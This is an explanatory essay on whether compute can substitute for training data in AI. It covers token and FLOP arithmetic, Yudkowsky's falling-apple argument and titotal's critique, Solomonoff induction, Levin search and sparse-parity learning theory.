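# Can an AI system become capable from very little training data, given enough compute?

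## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

AI systems such as ChatGPT acquire their abilities through training. A training program runs the system on many examples and adjusts the numbers inside it, a little at a time, until its output fits the examples. Training requires examples, which engineers call data, and arithmetic, which they call compute. Developers have spent the past decade increasing both. Whether they need both is an open question in machine learning. A system with very little data might still become capable if its developers could use as much compute as they liked, or the lack of data might limit its abilities in a way that more compute can't overcome.

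The main reason to take the first possibility seriously is that people learn from far less text than AI models do. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, estimates that a person who takes in about 2,000 words an hour has encountered some 200 million by adulthood. It estimates that frontier models, the most capable of the day, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. (A token is the unit of text a language model reads, on average about three quarters of an English word.) The essay describes the gap as close to a million-fold, but that holds only at the top of its range, since ten trillion tokens would be 50,000 times the human figure. The counts that developers publish are nearer the bottom. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives 33 trillion tokens for its larger model. *K2-Horizon* (2026),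 a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six openly released models, gives about 22 trillion for four of them. Researchers dispute what belongs in the human count, but measured in words alone, the models train on around 100,000 times as much as a person takes in.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They start at random values, so the model's output is noise at first. Training repeats a cycle in which the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then checks which token did come next and computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a 50% chance, and 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance.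 The average penalty over many tokens is called the loss. The program works backwards through the formula to find which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss, then moves them all slightly. In most of the *K2-Horizon* runs, one cycle covered about 20 million tokens, and there were 1.1 million cycles. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining, and it gives a model most of its knowledge and its general command of language.

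A model can reach a low loss on its training text by memorising it, so researchers hold some text back and measure the loss on that. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, held back about 660 million of their 23 billion tokens. If the loss on the training text keeps falling while the loss on the held-back text stalls or climbs, the model is overfitting, which means it has begun to fit accidental features of its training sample. Large models trained on small data sets are the most prone to overfitting, so it is the first obstacle to replacing data with compute. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, a model with eight times the parameters needed roughly five times the data to avoid a penalty from overfitting.

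Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Much of it comes from the learner's prior, which is the assumptions and information it has before it sees the data. For example, given the sequence 2, 4, 6, a learner that considers only straight-line rules will predict 8, while a learner open to every possible rule has no basis for choosing. The straight-line assumption reduces the need for further examples, but it would mislead the learner if the true rule were different. A neural network has a fairly weak prior when its parameters are random and a strong one after it has been trained on a trillion words.

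After pretraining, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the program adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded ones more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes rewards based on human preferences from "verifiable" rewards, which suit tasks with a correct answer, such as mathematics and code. A verifier is a program that checks answers automatically. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes this stage as a way of manufacturing data. The model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task, the verifier picks out the good ones, and the model learns to produce more like them. This works only if the model already has some chance of producing a correct answer. A network with random parameters could attempt a geometry proof for a very long time without receiving a reward.

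### Counting compute and data

Researchers count compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers such as one multiplication or one addition. Kaplan and colleagues also set out the usual rule for estimating it. To process one token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward calculation that finds the adjustments takes about twice as many, so the total is six:

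training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Estimation*, a guide to how the research institute Epoch AI fills its database of AI models, adds two refinements. The first multiplies the result by the number of passes the model makes over its data. The second applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network, and counts only the parameters active on that token. The rule leaves out some smaller computations and covers only training. Generating a token, as a model does in reinforcement learning, takes only the forward step, which uses about two operations per active parameter.

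For example, the 32-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* is dense, which means that every parameter is active on every token. It has 32.2 billion parameters by the relevant count and was trained on 21.92 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those two numbers is about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table applies the same arithmetic to a few other models. The parameter and token figures for Llama 3.1-405B, a 2024 model from Meta, come from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's own compute figure for that model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is close to the rule's result.

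| Model | Active parameters | Tokens read | Compute by the rule (FLOP) | Tokens as a multiple of 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon* 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 21.9 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 110,000 |
| *K2-Horizon* 36B, mixture of experts | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 6.1 × 10²³ | 110,000 |
| *K2-Horizon* 32B, dense | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 110,000 |
| *DeepSeek-V4* Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 165,000 |
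| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 16 trillion | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 80,000 |

Compute and data can evidently vary independently. The first three models were trained on the same amount of text, though their compute differed more than eightfold. Llama 3.1-405B was trained on half as much text as DeepSeek's model but used four times the compute.

Suppose a developer used the 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the dense 32B model to train on a person's 200 million tokens instead. That would be enough for about 110,000 passes over the data with a model of the same size, or a single pass with a model of some 3.5 quadrillion parameters. The developer could also use compute to generate new text from the old. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) groups repetition with paraphrasing and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) as ways of spending compute on "derived" tokens once the original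 supply is fixed. It is therefore easy to use up the compute, but the model may not learn anything from the last 109,000 passes.

The 6 in the rule multiplies every token the model processes, fresh or repeated, so the compute total doesn't show how much of the data is unique. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses U for the number of unique tokens and D for the total, which is U times the number of passes. A shortage of data means a small U. For example, a billion tokens read a hundred times and a hundred billion read once give the same D and require the same compute, but U is a hundred times smaller in the first case.

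Token counts also depend on how the text is split. *Motif 3* (2026), another developer's report, puts the training set at 12.5 trillion tokens by its own method and more than 15 trillion by any of the other methods it compared. That difference is small next to a factor of 100,000. Comparing different kinds of data is a bigger problem. Our World in Data's *Datapoints used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) counts words for language, images for vision and timesteps for games, and warns that the totals are comparable only within one domain.

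### Three versions of the question

"Very little data" can mean three things, and people who argue about the question often have different ones in mind.

On the strictest reading, "very little training data" means little data of any sort. The model starts from random parameters and has unlimited compute, but it gets only a small, fixed body of text, with no simulator to practise in and no help from a model trained on more text. Researchers call a milder form of this data-constrained training. A natural way to score a method is by its asymptote, the loss it approaches as compute grows without limit on the same data. If a model learned fluent English from 200 million words under the strict conditions, that would not show whether a simulator could have replaced those words, or how much data the model would need for its next skill. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that even if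 one treats the trillions of pretraining tokens as the counterpart of human evolution, a trained model today still needs examples from hundreds of experts for each added skill, while an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors.

A second reading is *little human-made data*, where the system has a simulator, a set of rules or a verifier to learn from. The standard example is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from the rules alone through self-play, meaning that it played against itself. *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, a forecasting note, lists it among the three largest publicly documented training runs as of 2020, each with a compute cost in the low millions of dollars. Compute replaced human data in this case, but the program still learned from millions of games, and the rules of Go identified the winner of each one.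 Nothing comparable can score a paragraph of history or a piece of legal advice, so the success does not carry over to a learner that has only a small amount of text.

The label "zero data" needs care for this reason. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system in which a language model invents its own programming problems. The model proposes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to confirm that it works and to get the true output. The model then trains on puzzles made from these pieces, such as predicting the output or recovering the input. No person writes any of the problems, but the published algorithm requires a pretrained language model, which has already learned from a large amount of human text.

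The remaining sense is *little new data* for a model already trained on a great deal. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a single, carefully chosen mathematics problem improved a pretrained model's results in physics, chemistry and biology as well as mathematics. In a less extreme case, mentioned in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers produced highly capable models by further training on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model. One mathematics problem cannot contain physics, chemistry and biology, so the extra training probably made the model better at using knowledge already in its parameters. These results show that a model can become capable from little new data if it has already been trained on a great deal, but they give no reason to expect the same of a model that hasn't.

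### What counts as capable

The answer also depends on how capable the system must be. The lowest bar is low loss on text held back from training. Most controlled experiments report loss because it is easy to measure and changes smoothly. But it is an average over every token, including commas and the predictable ends of stock phrases, so small differences can matter. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling a model's parameters lowered its loss by only about 5%.

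A narrow skill, such as playing Go or solving competition mathematics, is a more practical standard of capability. General competence is much more demanding because it requires handling many kinds of task, including ones nobody prepared the system for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word "jagged" to describe the gap between the two. When it was published in February 2026, leading systems performed at gold-medal level in mathematics competitions, but simple errors could still derail them in projects with many steps. A method that produces one narrow skill from little data may be valuable without bringing general competence any closer. The comparison with humans concerns general competence, which also has the highest stakes.

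### Why forecasts depend on the answer

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It also finds that language data sets are growing 3.7-fold a year. The largest public collections, before filtering, are roughly ten times the size of the largest training sets, so at that rate training sets would reach the size of those collections in under two years. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) starts from the premise that available compute grows far faster than available data.

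If compute can replace data, a shortage of text does not slow progress, and forecasters can keep extrapolating from chips and budgets. If it cannot, the pace depends on how fast developers find other material to train on, such as expert demonstrations or tasks with verifiers. If compute can replace only some of the data, forecasters need to know how much more compute makes up for having half the data, and at what point extra compute stops helping.

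Inefficient learning may matter less than it seems. *The data black hole at the center of AI* emphasizes how inefficiently models learn, but it also points out that a developer trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Inefficient learning can therefore still be worthwhile if the tasks are common enough for the developer to gather examples in advance. But many jobs also involve problems that no one could have collected examples of beforehand. The shortage of examples would persist for those problems unless automated researchers find a way to make models learn from less data, as the essay says the AI companies plan.

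## The argument that computation can replace observation

The idea that a good enough reasoner could do without most of the data predates today's language models. Its best-known statement is in two essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), he works out how much evidence it takes to find a correct theory. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he claims that everyday observations contain far more evidence than that, and that people waste nearly all of it. If he is right about both, a system with enough compute could learn what people know from a small fraction of the observations they have made.

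### How much evidence a theory takes

Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another. Suppose exactly one of 100 million initially equally likely hypotheses is correct. Each bit of evidence removes, on average, half of the remaining wrong ones. After 20 bits, about a hundred are left. After 27 bits, fewer than one wrong hypothesis is expected to remain, and the correct one has a better than even chance. In general, finding one hypothesis among N takes about log₂ N bits, and reaching 99% confidence in it takes only about seven more.

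Yudkowsky uses this rule to defend a remark by Einstein. In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington led expeditions to test general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the results contradicted the theory, he replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein must already have had a great deal of evidence to pick out the right equations from all the possible ones. He thinks it would be an odd coincidence if Einstein had just enough evidence to notice the theory but lacked the few extra bits needed to be sure of it.

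Readers objected in the comments that Einstein may simply have been lucky. Most theorists believe in their theories and most are wrong, but nobody retells the confident remarks of the ones who failed. One commenter suggested that for every physicist who bet on the right branch of mathematics, dozens had probably bet on another. The objection is fair in Einstein's case, since a lucky guesser needs no evidence. But a system that guessed blindly among 100 million theories would be right once in 100 million tries, and it couldn't tell which try that was. Any learner that succeeds reliably needs the 27 bits. More compute can help it use the evidence it has, but doesn't reduce the amount it needs. Yudkowsky likewise says that neither conscious nor unconscious thought can find one target in a million with only 19 bits of evidence.

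### The alien message and the falling apple

Put together, the two essays give an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. A learner can find the right hypothesis among N equally likely ones with about log₂ N bits of relevant evidence.
2. The basic laws of nature are short, so finding them takes a modest number of bits.
3. Even a brief observation, such as a few frames of video, carries millions of bits.
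4. People took centuries to find those laws because they make poor use of their evidence.
5. A reasoner with much more compute could therefore find them from far fewer observations.

*That Alien Message* makes the case through a story. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that delivers one bit a second. The bits form a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each, about half a megabyte, which takes a month and a half to arrive. Scientists then have ten years to study it before the next grid comes. Their two leading theories are that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or that it is a cellular automaton, a pattern that evolves by fixed local rules. To guard against overfitting, they show only the first 32 rows to students who haven't seen the grid and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. The second grid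 rules out the automaton within 128 bits, and the scientists work out accelerations from the third. By the fifth, new grids look almost exactly as they expected.

The story illustrates what careful reasoners could do if the frames contained enough information. It can't show that real frames do, because Yudkowsky chose what his contained. He makes his claim about the real world in a single passage about a "Bayesian superintelligence", meaning one that revises its probabilities correctly as evidence comes in. He writes that, with a webcam attached, it would have invented general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, and might even guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass. He claims only that the theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", and perhaps not the dominant one compared with Newton's mechanics.

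He also concedes some limits. A learner cannot expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and a learner can infer nothing about a quantity from a bit that has no correlation with it. But he argues that humans fall very far short of these limits. He uses the mathematics of Solomonoff induction to describe how an ideal reasoner would perform.

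### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, worked out in the 1960s a recipe for prediction that assumes very little about the world. It assumes only that some computer program generates the observations, and it treats every possible program as a hypothesis. In its simplest form it has five steps:

1. Write the observations as a string of 0s and 1s.
2. List every program that some fixed general-purpose computer can run.
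3. Give each program a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and every extra bit halves the weight.
4. Run all the programs and discard those whose output conflicts with the observations so far.
5. Predict the next bit by comparing the total weight of the surviving programs that output 0 next with the total weight of those that output 1.

Suppose the observations are 01010101. A program that prints 01 forever fits them, and so does one that prints 01 four times and then only 1s. If the first program is 10 bits long and the second is 20, the first gets 1,024 times the weight, so the recipe predicts that the next digit is 0. Simple explanations start with more weight, but a complicated one can end up with the most if later observations rule out the simpler ones.

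A short proof shows why this learner needs so little correction. Suppose the program that generates the observations is K bits long. It starts with weight 2⁻ᴷ, and the learner never discards it because it always fits the observations. Each time the learner predicts wrongly, programs holding at least half of the remaining weight predicted the wrong bit, and the learner discards them. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start (Solomonoff's rules for writing programs ensure this), so after m mistakes at most 2⁻ᵐ remains. That remaining weight includes the true program's 2⁻ᴷ, so m cannot be larger than K. If the observations came from a 500-bit program, the learner would make at most 500 wrong predictions, however long it ran.

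That limit applies to mistakes, and a learner can go a long time without making any. If two programs make the same predictions for the next billion bits, observing those bits leaves their relative weights as they were at the start.

The starting weights also depend on the choice of programming language, since a hypothesis may have a short program in one language and a long one in another. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translator of fixed length, so the choice stops mattering with enough data, but it can matter more than the observations when data are scarce. If the translator is 1,000 bits long and the observations supply 100 bits, the choice of language may decide which hypothesis is ahead. Even this nearly assumption-free learner therefore has a prior, which has the most influence when there is little data.

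No computer can carry out the recipe in full. There are infinitely many programs, and some of them run forever without producing another bit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all the programs that never finish. A computer waiting for a program's next bit therefore cannot always determine whether to discard the program or wait longer. It can keep getting closer to the correct weights, but it can never calculate how close it is.

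### What a computable version would cost

Leonid Levin, a Soviet-born mathematician, published a version in 1973 that a computer can run. Levin search divides its time among all programs, giving a program of L bits a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of the total. When the time runs out, it doubles the total and starts again, so it never gets stuck on a program that produces no output. If some program of L bits solves the problem in t steps, and the computer can check answers quickly, Levin search finds a solution within roughly 2ᴸ × t steps.

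The factor 2ᴸ makes this search impractical. A 100-bit program, which is only about as long as 12 characters of text, would require 1.3 × 10³⁰ trials. The largest training run with a published estimate used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so even if each trial took a single operation, the search would take as much compute as 2,500 of those runs. Growth in compute helps very little. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for frontier models, each year would extend the search by about 2.3 bits, and getting from 100 bits to 500 would take more than 170 years.

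A neural network is a much longer program than that. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 500 billion bits at the usual 16 bits per parameter, and no exhaustive search could reach it. Ordinary training can, because it gradually corrects a single program instead of trying programs one after another. This makes the computation feasible but gives up Solomonoff's guarantee of favouring the simplest explanation. Training also uses the examples to guide the search as well as to check its results.

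*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist who worked at Amazon and Google Brain, makes a related distinction between what could in principle be inferred from data and what a learner can actually work out. Cryptography depends on this difference. A long enough encrypted file of ordinary English typically determines a 128-bit key, because only one key will turn it into readable text. But trying every key would take up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts, and nobody knows a much faster way to break a good cipher, so a developer in that position would have plenty of data but too little compute.

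The essay also discusses the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. The list and a map determine the answer, but checking every route through 200 cities would take longer than the universe has existed. This is a weaker example because the best method can be much faster than checking every route. Programs that exploit the structure of the problem have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities. The author admits that such hard problems don't prove a limit on learning, although learning theorists have proved trade-offs between data and compute for some particular tasks.

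The essay is more convincing when it treats a learner's starting assumptions as a form of knowledge, which has to come from somewhere. In the extreme case, a network whose random starting parameters happened to match those of a fully trained model would need no training, because it would already contain the results. The essay concludes that a superintelligence with no knowledge of the world is mathematically impossible. That claim is too strong, since Solomonoff's learner starts with nothing except a preference for short programs. But that learner can't be built, and any real system has to get its knowledge from its designers, from evolution or from data.

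### Testing the apple

The most detailed examination of the apple claim is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. In it, titotal takes the claim to mean that three frames would make Newtonian gravity one of the most probable theories, and that a frame of an apple and a frame of grass together would give general relativity a fairly high probability. This is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's wording requires.

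titotal accepts that the first few frames would teach a good reasoner a lot. The patterns near the middle of a turning apple shift further than those near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame makes it possible to see acceleration. After that the returns shrink quickly, because frame 2,001 adds hardly anything to the first 2,000. A 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on delivers an enormous number of bits that are of no use to anyone. This undermines the step from millions of bits to plentiful evidence, since the bits that matter are those on which rival hypotheses disagree.

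The frames contain very few of those. Newton's theory says that all masses attract one another, but a video of two apples falling side by side doesn't show them moving towards each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple a little over a nanometre in ten seconds if nothing else acted on it. (titotal's figure for the distance is about a tenth of that, apparently because of a mistake in dividing by the mass, but the conclusion is the same.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s, but he needed a delicate balance, heavy lead balls and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

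Several other explanations fit the frames equally well. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's account, the machine would have to assume an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. The spaceship explanation might well lead a clever machine to general relativity, since Einstein himself started from the thought that a person in a closed box cannot tell acceleration from gravity. But the machine could not determine from the frames whether the theory was true. titotal's two pictures illustrate the problem, since both are computer graphics made with software that contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

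The difference between Newton and Einstein is even harder to see. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes the predicted fall of an apple by a fraction of roughly

GM / Rc² ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. At 30 frames a second, the first and third frames are a fifteenth of a second apart. An apple released at the first frame falls about 2 centimetres in that time. The two theories disagree about the distance by some 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, which is less than the width of an atom. If the webcam's picture is a metre across and has 1,000 pixels in each row, one pixel covers a millimetre, tens of millions of times the difference.

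Even if the machine already knew the exact strength of gravity and could locate the apple to within a tenth of a millimetre, with independent random errors, it would need around 60 trillion such clips to gain a single bit of evidence for one theory over the other. But it would have to estimate the strength of gravity from the same frames, and a tiny adjustment to that estimate would account for the difference between the theories. Astronomers had better evidence. Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives an older figure of 38), and starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds.

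### What the prior can and cannot do

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities, multiplies the odds of general relativity against Newton's theory before seeing the frames by how much more probable the frames are under general relativity. That multiplier is 1 to many decimal places, so the frames leave the odds almost exactly unchanged.

Yudkowsky's defenders in the comments accepted this and argued that his claim was about the prior. One pointed out that Newton's and Einstein's theories both predict an attraction close to the inverse-square law at everyday scales, so observing that law favours neither. The commenter argued that people treat Newton's theory as the default because they learn it first and find its mathematics easier. A mind that had spent lifetimes on curved geometry might find Einstein's equations, which fit on one short line, about as simple as Newton's. titotal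 replied that Newton's theory takes fewer symbols to write and much less code to simulate, and that the simplest program for a falling apple would contain neither theory, only a constant downward acceleration. The commenter answered that ease of simulation is the wrong test, because a law that is short to state can still take a lot of computation to simulate.

titotal and the commenter agreed more than the tone of the original post suggests. titotal conceded that general relativity may well be the simplest theory for someone who knows what Einstein knew, including the laws of electromagnetism and the evidence that light always travels at the same speed. The commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim and said it might be an overstatement. They still disagree about how long each theory would be as a program for a learner who knows no physics. If general relativity took 20 bits more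 than Newton's theory, it would start at odds of a million to one against and stay there until the machine observed something like Mercury's orbit.

Other commenters pointed out that a program that predicts a video has to produce the pixels, so whichever theory it uses, it must also describe the camera, the light, the apple and the planet underneath. One argued that this description would be much longer than the laws of physics, and guessed that an ideal reasoner would therefore favour stranger laws if they made the rest easier to specify. Another thought that the laws would fit in a kilobyte and the rest in about a megabyte, so a gigabyte of video might be enough. A third recalled that Yudkowsky puts the laws at about 500 bits. Nobody in the discussion measured any of these quantities.

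Read literally, the weak claim is true of an ideal reasoner, but it would be true without the apple, because Solomonoff's learner considers every computable theory before it sees the first frame. Compute supplies the list of candidate theories in this example, but identifying the right one requires an observation about which they make different predictions.

Physics also suits the argument unusually well because its laws are compact. One commenter noted that astronomers can work out what distant stars are made of from a little starlight but can't locate islands on a planet orbiting one of them. titotal answered that even the successes rely on laws that people established by experiment on Earth. Much of general competence consists of facts more like the locations of those islands. No short law implies the English word for a dog or the winner of a particular battle, so a learner has to get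 such facts from data.

A rough calculation gives no reason to think that a human-sized body of text contains too little information to teach English. Matching 30,000 words to 30,000 meanings that a learner already had would take about 400,000 bits, and grammar and general knowledge would add to that requirement. By the mathematician Claude Shannon's old estimate of around one bit per letter, the 200 million words that a person hears or reads by adulthood contain something like a billion bits. The calculation does not show whether a training method could extract that information with a feasible amount of compute.

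### Compute as the engine of search

A more practical argument for compute comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reviews work on chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more compute eventually did better. He names two such methods, search and learning.

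Sutton argues in the essay against building researchers' knowledge into systems by hand. He does not argue that systems can do without data, though people sometimes cite the essay as if it said that compute is all that matters. In vision, as *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* recounts, researchers once wrote programs that counted the edges in an image and the directions they ran in. Convolutional networks then learned their own features but kept the built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in the picture. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, have even fewer built-in assumptions and must learn such regularities from examples. Removing assumptions weakens a system's prior, so the system generally needs more data. Sutton's history therefore supports using more compute, but it gives little support to doing so with very little data. Search in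 games like chess is a partial exception, because the rules let a program explore positions that no person has ever recorded.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay begun in 2024 and still being revised in 2026, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern defines intelligence as "sufficient compute applied to search over programs", where the aim is to predict or optimise something and the best solution is a fairly long program. This definition resembles Solomonoff induction with a finite compute budget. It implies that more compute should produce more capable systems, because a larger budget lets the search reach longer and better programs. The essay's main proposal, which Gwern labels "unlikely", is that vastly larger networks could learn from far less text.

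But a search also needs some way to tell good programs from bad ones. In chess the rules provide it, and in mathematics a verifier often can. A language model is tested on how well it predicts text, and a small collection of text is a weak test because many programs can pass it, including some that have only memorised the collection. With more compute, the search finds more programs that pass, but the prior and the training method determine which one the developer gets.

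## What learning theory says computation can and cannot supply

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how much data and computation a learner needs. One of its standard puzzles is simple enough that both can be calculated. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, describe it as a light bulb controlled by only some of the switches in a long row. Flipping any one of those switches turns the bulb on or off. The learner sees random settings of all the switches, along with whether the bulb is on for each one, and has to find out which switches control it. Mathematicians call this rule a sparse parity, because the bulb's state depends on whether an odd or even number of the controlling switches are up.

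### Trading examples for computation

Suppose exactly 10 of 1,000 switches matter. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of 10, so identifying the right one takes about 78 bits. Each random example supplies at most one bit. After 60 examples, about 230,000 sets still fit the data, and no amount of computation can identify the right one. After 100 examples, the chance that even one wrong set still fits is about one in five million.

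The learner still has to find the candidate that fits, and the obvious way is to check them one by one. A wrong candidate fails after two examples on average, at about ten operations per example, so a full search takes around 5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is slightly more than the training compute of the dense 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model.

A faster search exists. Bhattacharyya, Gadekar and Rajgopal (2015) report in *On learning k-parities with and without noise* that the fastest known method using so few examples takes roughly as many steps as there are ways to choose 5 switches, or about 8 × 10¹². A computer can do this by listing every set of five switches and recording, for each of the 100 examples, whether an odd number of the five are up. It then looks for two sets whose records combine to match the bulb's state in every example. The records would take up more than 100 terabytes.

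With slightly more than 1,000 examples, the learner can solve for the rule instead of searching for it. It assigns each switch an unknown, equal to 1 if the switch matters and 0 if it doesn't. Each example shows whether the unknowns for the raised switches add up to an odd or an even number, which gives one equation. This many equations almost always have a single solution, and Gaussian elimination, which combines equations until each unknown stands alone, finds it in about 10⁹ steps.

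| Method | Examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Check every candidate | about 100 | about 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Match sets of five | about 100 | about 8 × 10¹² |
| Linear algebra | slightly over 1,000 | about 10⁹ |

Ten times the data therefore reduces the work by a factor of about 8,000 compared with the best known search. In an intermediate method that Bhattacharyya and colleagues analyse, doubling the number of examples cuts the running time roughly a thousandfold when ten switches matter. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* gives another intermediate method, which keeps the running time of linear algebra but needs only about 500 examples, apart from a constant factor. *On statistics, computation and scalability* (2013) describes the same pattern in ordinary statistics, where a larger data set lets an analyst switch to a faster method without losing accuracy.

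### Noise and gradient training

Linear algebra works only if the examples are correct. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman explain in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that elimination adds many examples together, so their errors accumulate. If just 1% of the recorded bulb states are wrong, a sum of 500 of them is right about 50.002% of the time, barely better than chance.

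Noise increases the amount of data needed much less than the amount of computation. Even if a quarter of the records were wrong, several hundred examples would in principle be enough to identify the rule. But the best running time that Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite for that case is roughly 10¹⁶ steps, leaving out the smaller terms in the formula. Blum and colleagues reduce the computation for noisy parities with an algorithm that uses far more examples than it needs to determine the rule, which lets it build each sum from only a few of them.

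Neural networks normally learn by gradient training, which adjusts parameters by averaging a correction over many examples, rather than by elimination. Theorists study it through the statistical-query model, in which a learner never sees individual examples. It can only request averages, such as how often the first two switches are both up while the bulb is on, and each average comes with some error. Sparse parities are nearly the worst case for this kind of learner because a guess that includes nine of the ten important switches predicts the bulb correctly half the time, the same as a guess that includes none.

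Edelman and colleagues turn this into a budget. Gradient training with noisy averages fails on at least some rules unless

parameters × updates × examples ÷ probability of success

exceeds roughly half the number of candidates. (The theorem uses the precision of the averages, and the number of examples stands in for that here.) For 10 switches out of 1,000, the total has to reach about 10²³. A network with a billion parameters and a million examples would need at least 100 million updates to have a good chance of success. A developer short of examples could use a larger network or train for longer. Another option is to make many attempts that each have a small chance of working.

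Edelman and colleagues confirmed this in about 200,000 training runs on smaller versions of the puzzle. They varied the data from 100 to a million examples and the width of the network from 10 to 100,000 neurons. Wide networks learned the rule from data sets that were too small for narrow ones. Their explanation is that each neuron starts with random connections, and a few happen to start close to the right switches and need fewer examples. A wider network has more of these neurons. Extra width only helped in these experiments, although older theory predicts that larger models overfit more. Training also took many more updates when there was barely enough data.

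Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that ordinary networks learn small sparse parities in close to the number of steps theory requires. The loss stays flat for most of that time and then drops suddenly, so a developer watching it could easily give up too early.

The bound depends on the averages being imprecise. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that a learner can reconstruct single examples from averages over small batches if the error in each average is less than half of one example's share of it. The learner could then use any method on those examples, including linear algebra.

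More data doesn't always save compute either. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a puzzle with 20 switches, of which 6 mattered. It learned the rule from 16,384 repeated examples with about a hundredth of the compute it needed when every update used all 1,048,576 possible settings. Examples with random labels gave a similar speedup, and adjusting the starting values or learning rates of the layers removed much of the difference. The smaller data set therefore mostly made up for poor training settings. It was also about a thousand times larger than the 15 or so bits needed to identify the rule.

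Sparse parity shows that compute can replace data and that the amount of compute needed can be large, but it doesn't show how much is needed for text. Language is much easier to learn by gradient training because partial knowledge helps. A model that has learned only which words are common already predicts text better than one that has learned nothing.

### Structure and facts

The 78 bits are a minimum because the choice of switches is arbitrary. Nothing else the learner knows implies that choice, so the learner has to observe it. After that, it can calculate the bulb's state for any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. More generally, structure is whatever a learner can work out from what it already has, and facts are what it has to observe.

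A computer can calculate π to a trillion digits without measuring anything. But no accepted theory predicts that the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, has about 206.77 times the electron's mass, so physicists had to measure it. A stranger's birthday can't be calculated either. Specifying one day out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits of information, and a system with unlimited compute and every mathematics book ever written would still have a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the right day.

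*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) similarly distinguishes arbitrary facts, which the training data do not determine, from systematic ones such as arithmetic. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves a lower bound on errors about arbitrary facts that applies to any learning algorithm. The bound depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If many birthdays appear only once, many others have probably not appeared at all, and a model that answers questions about those can only guess.

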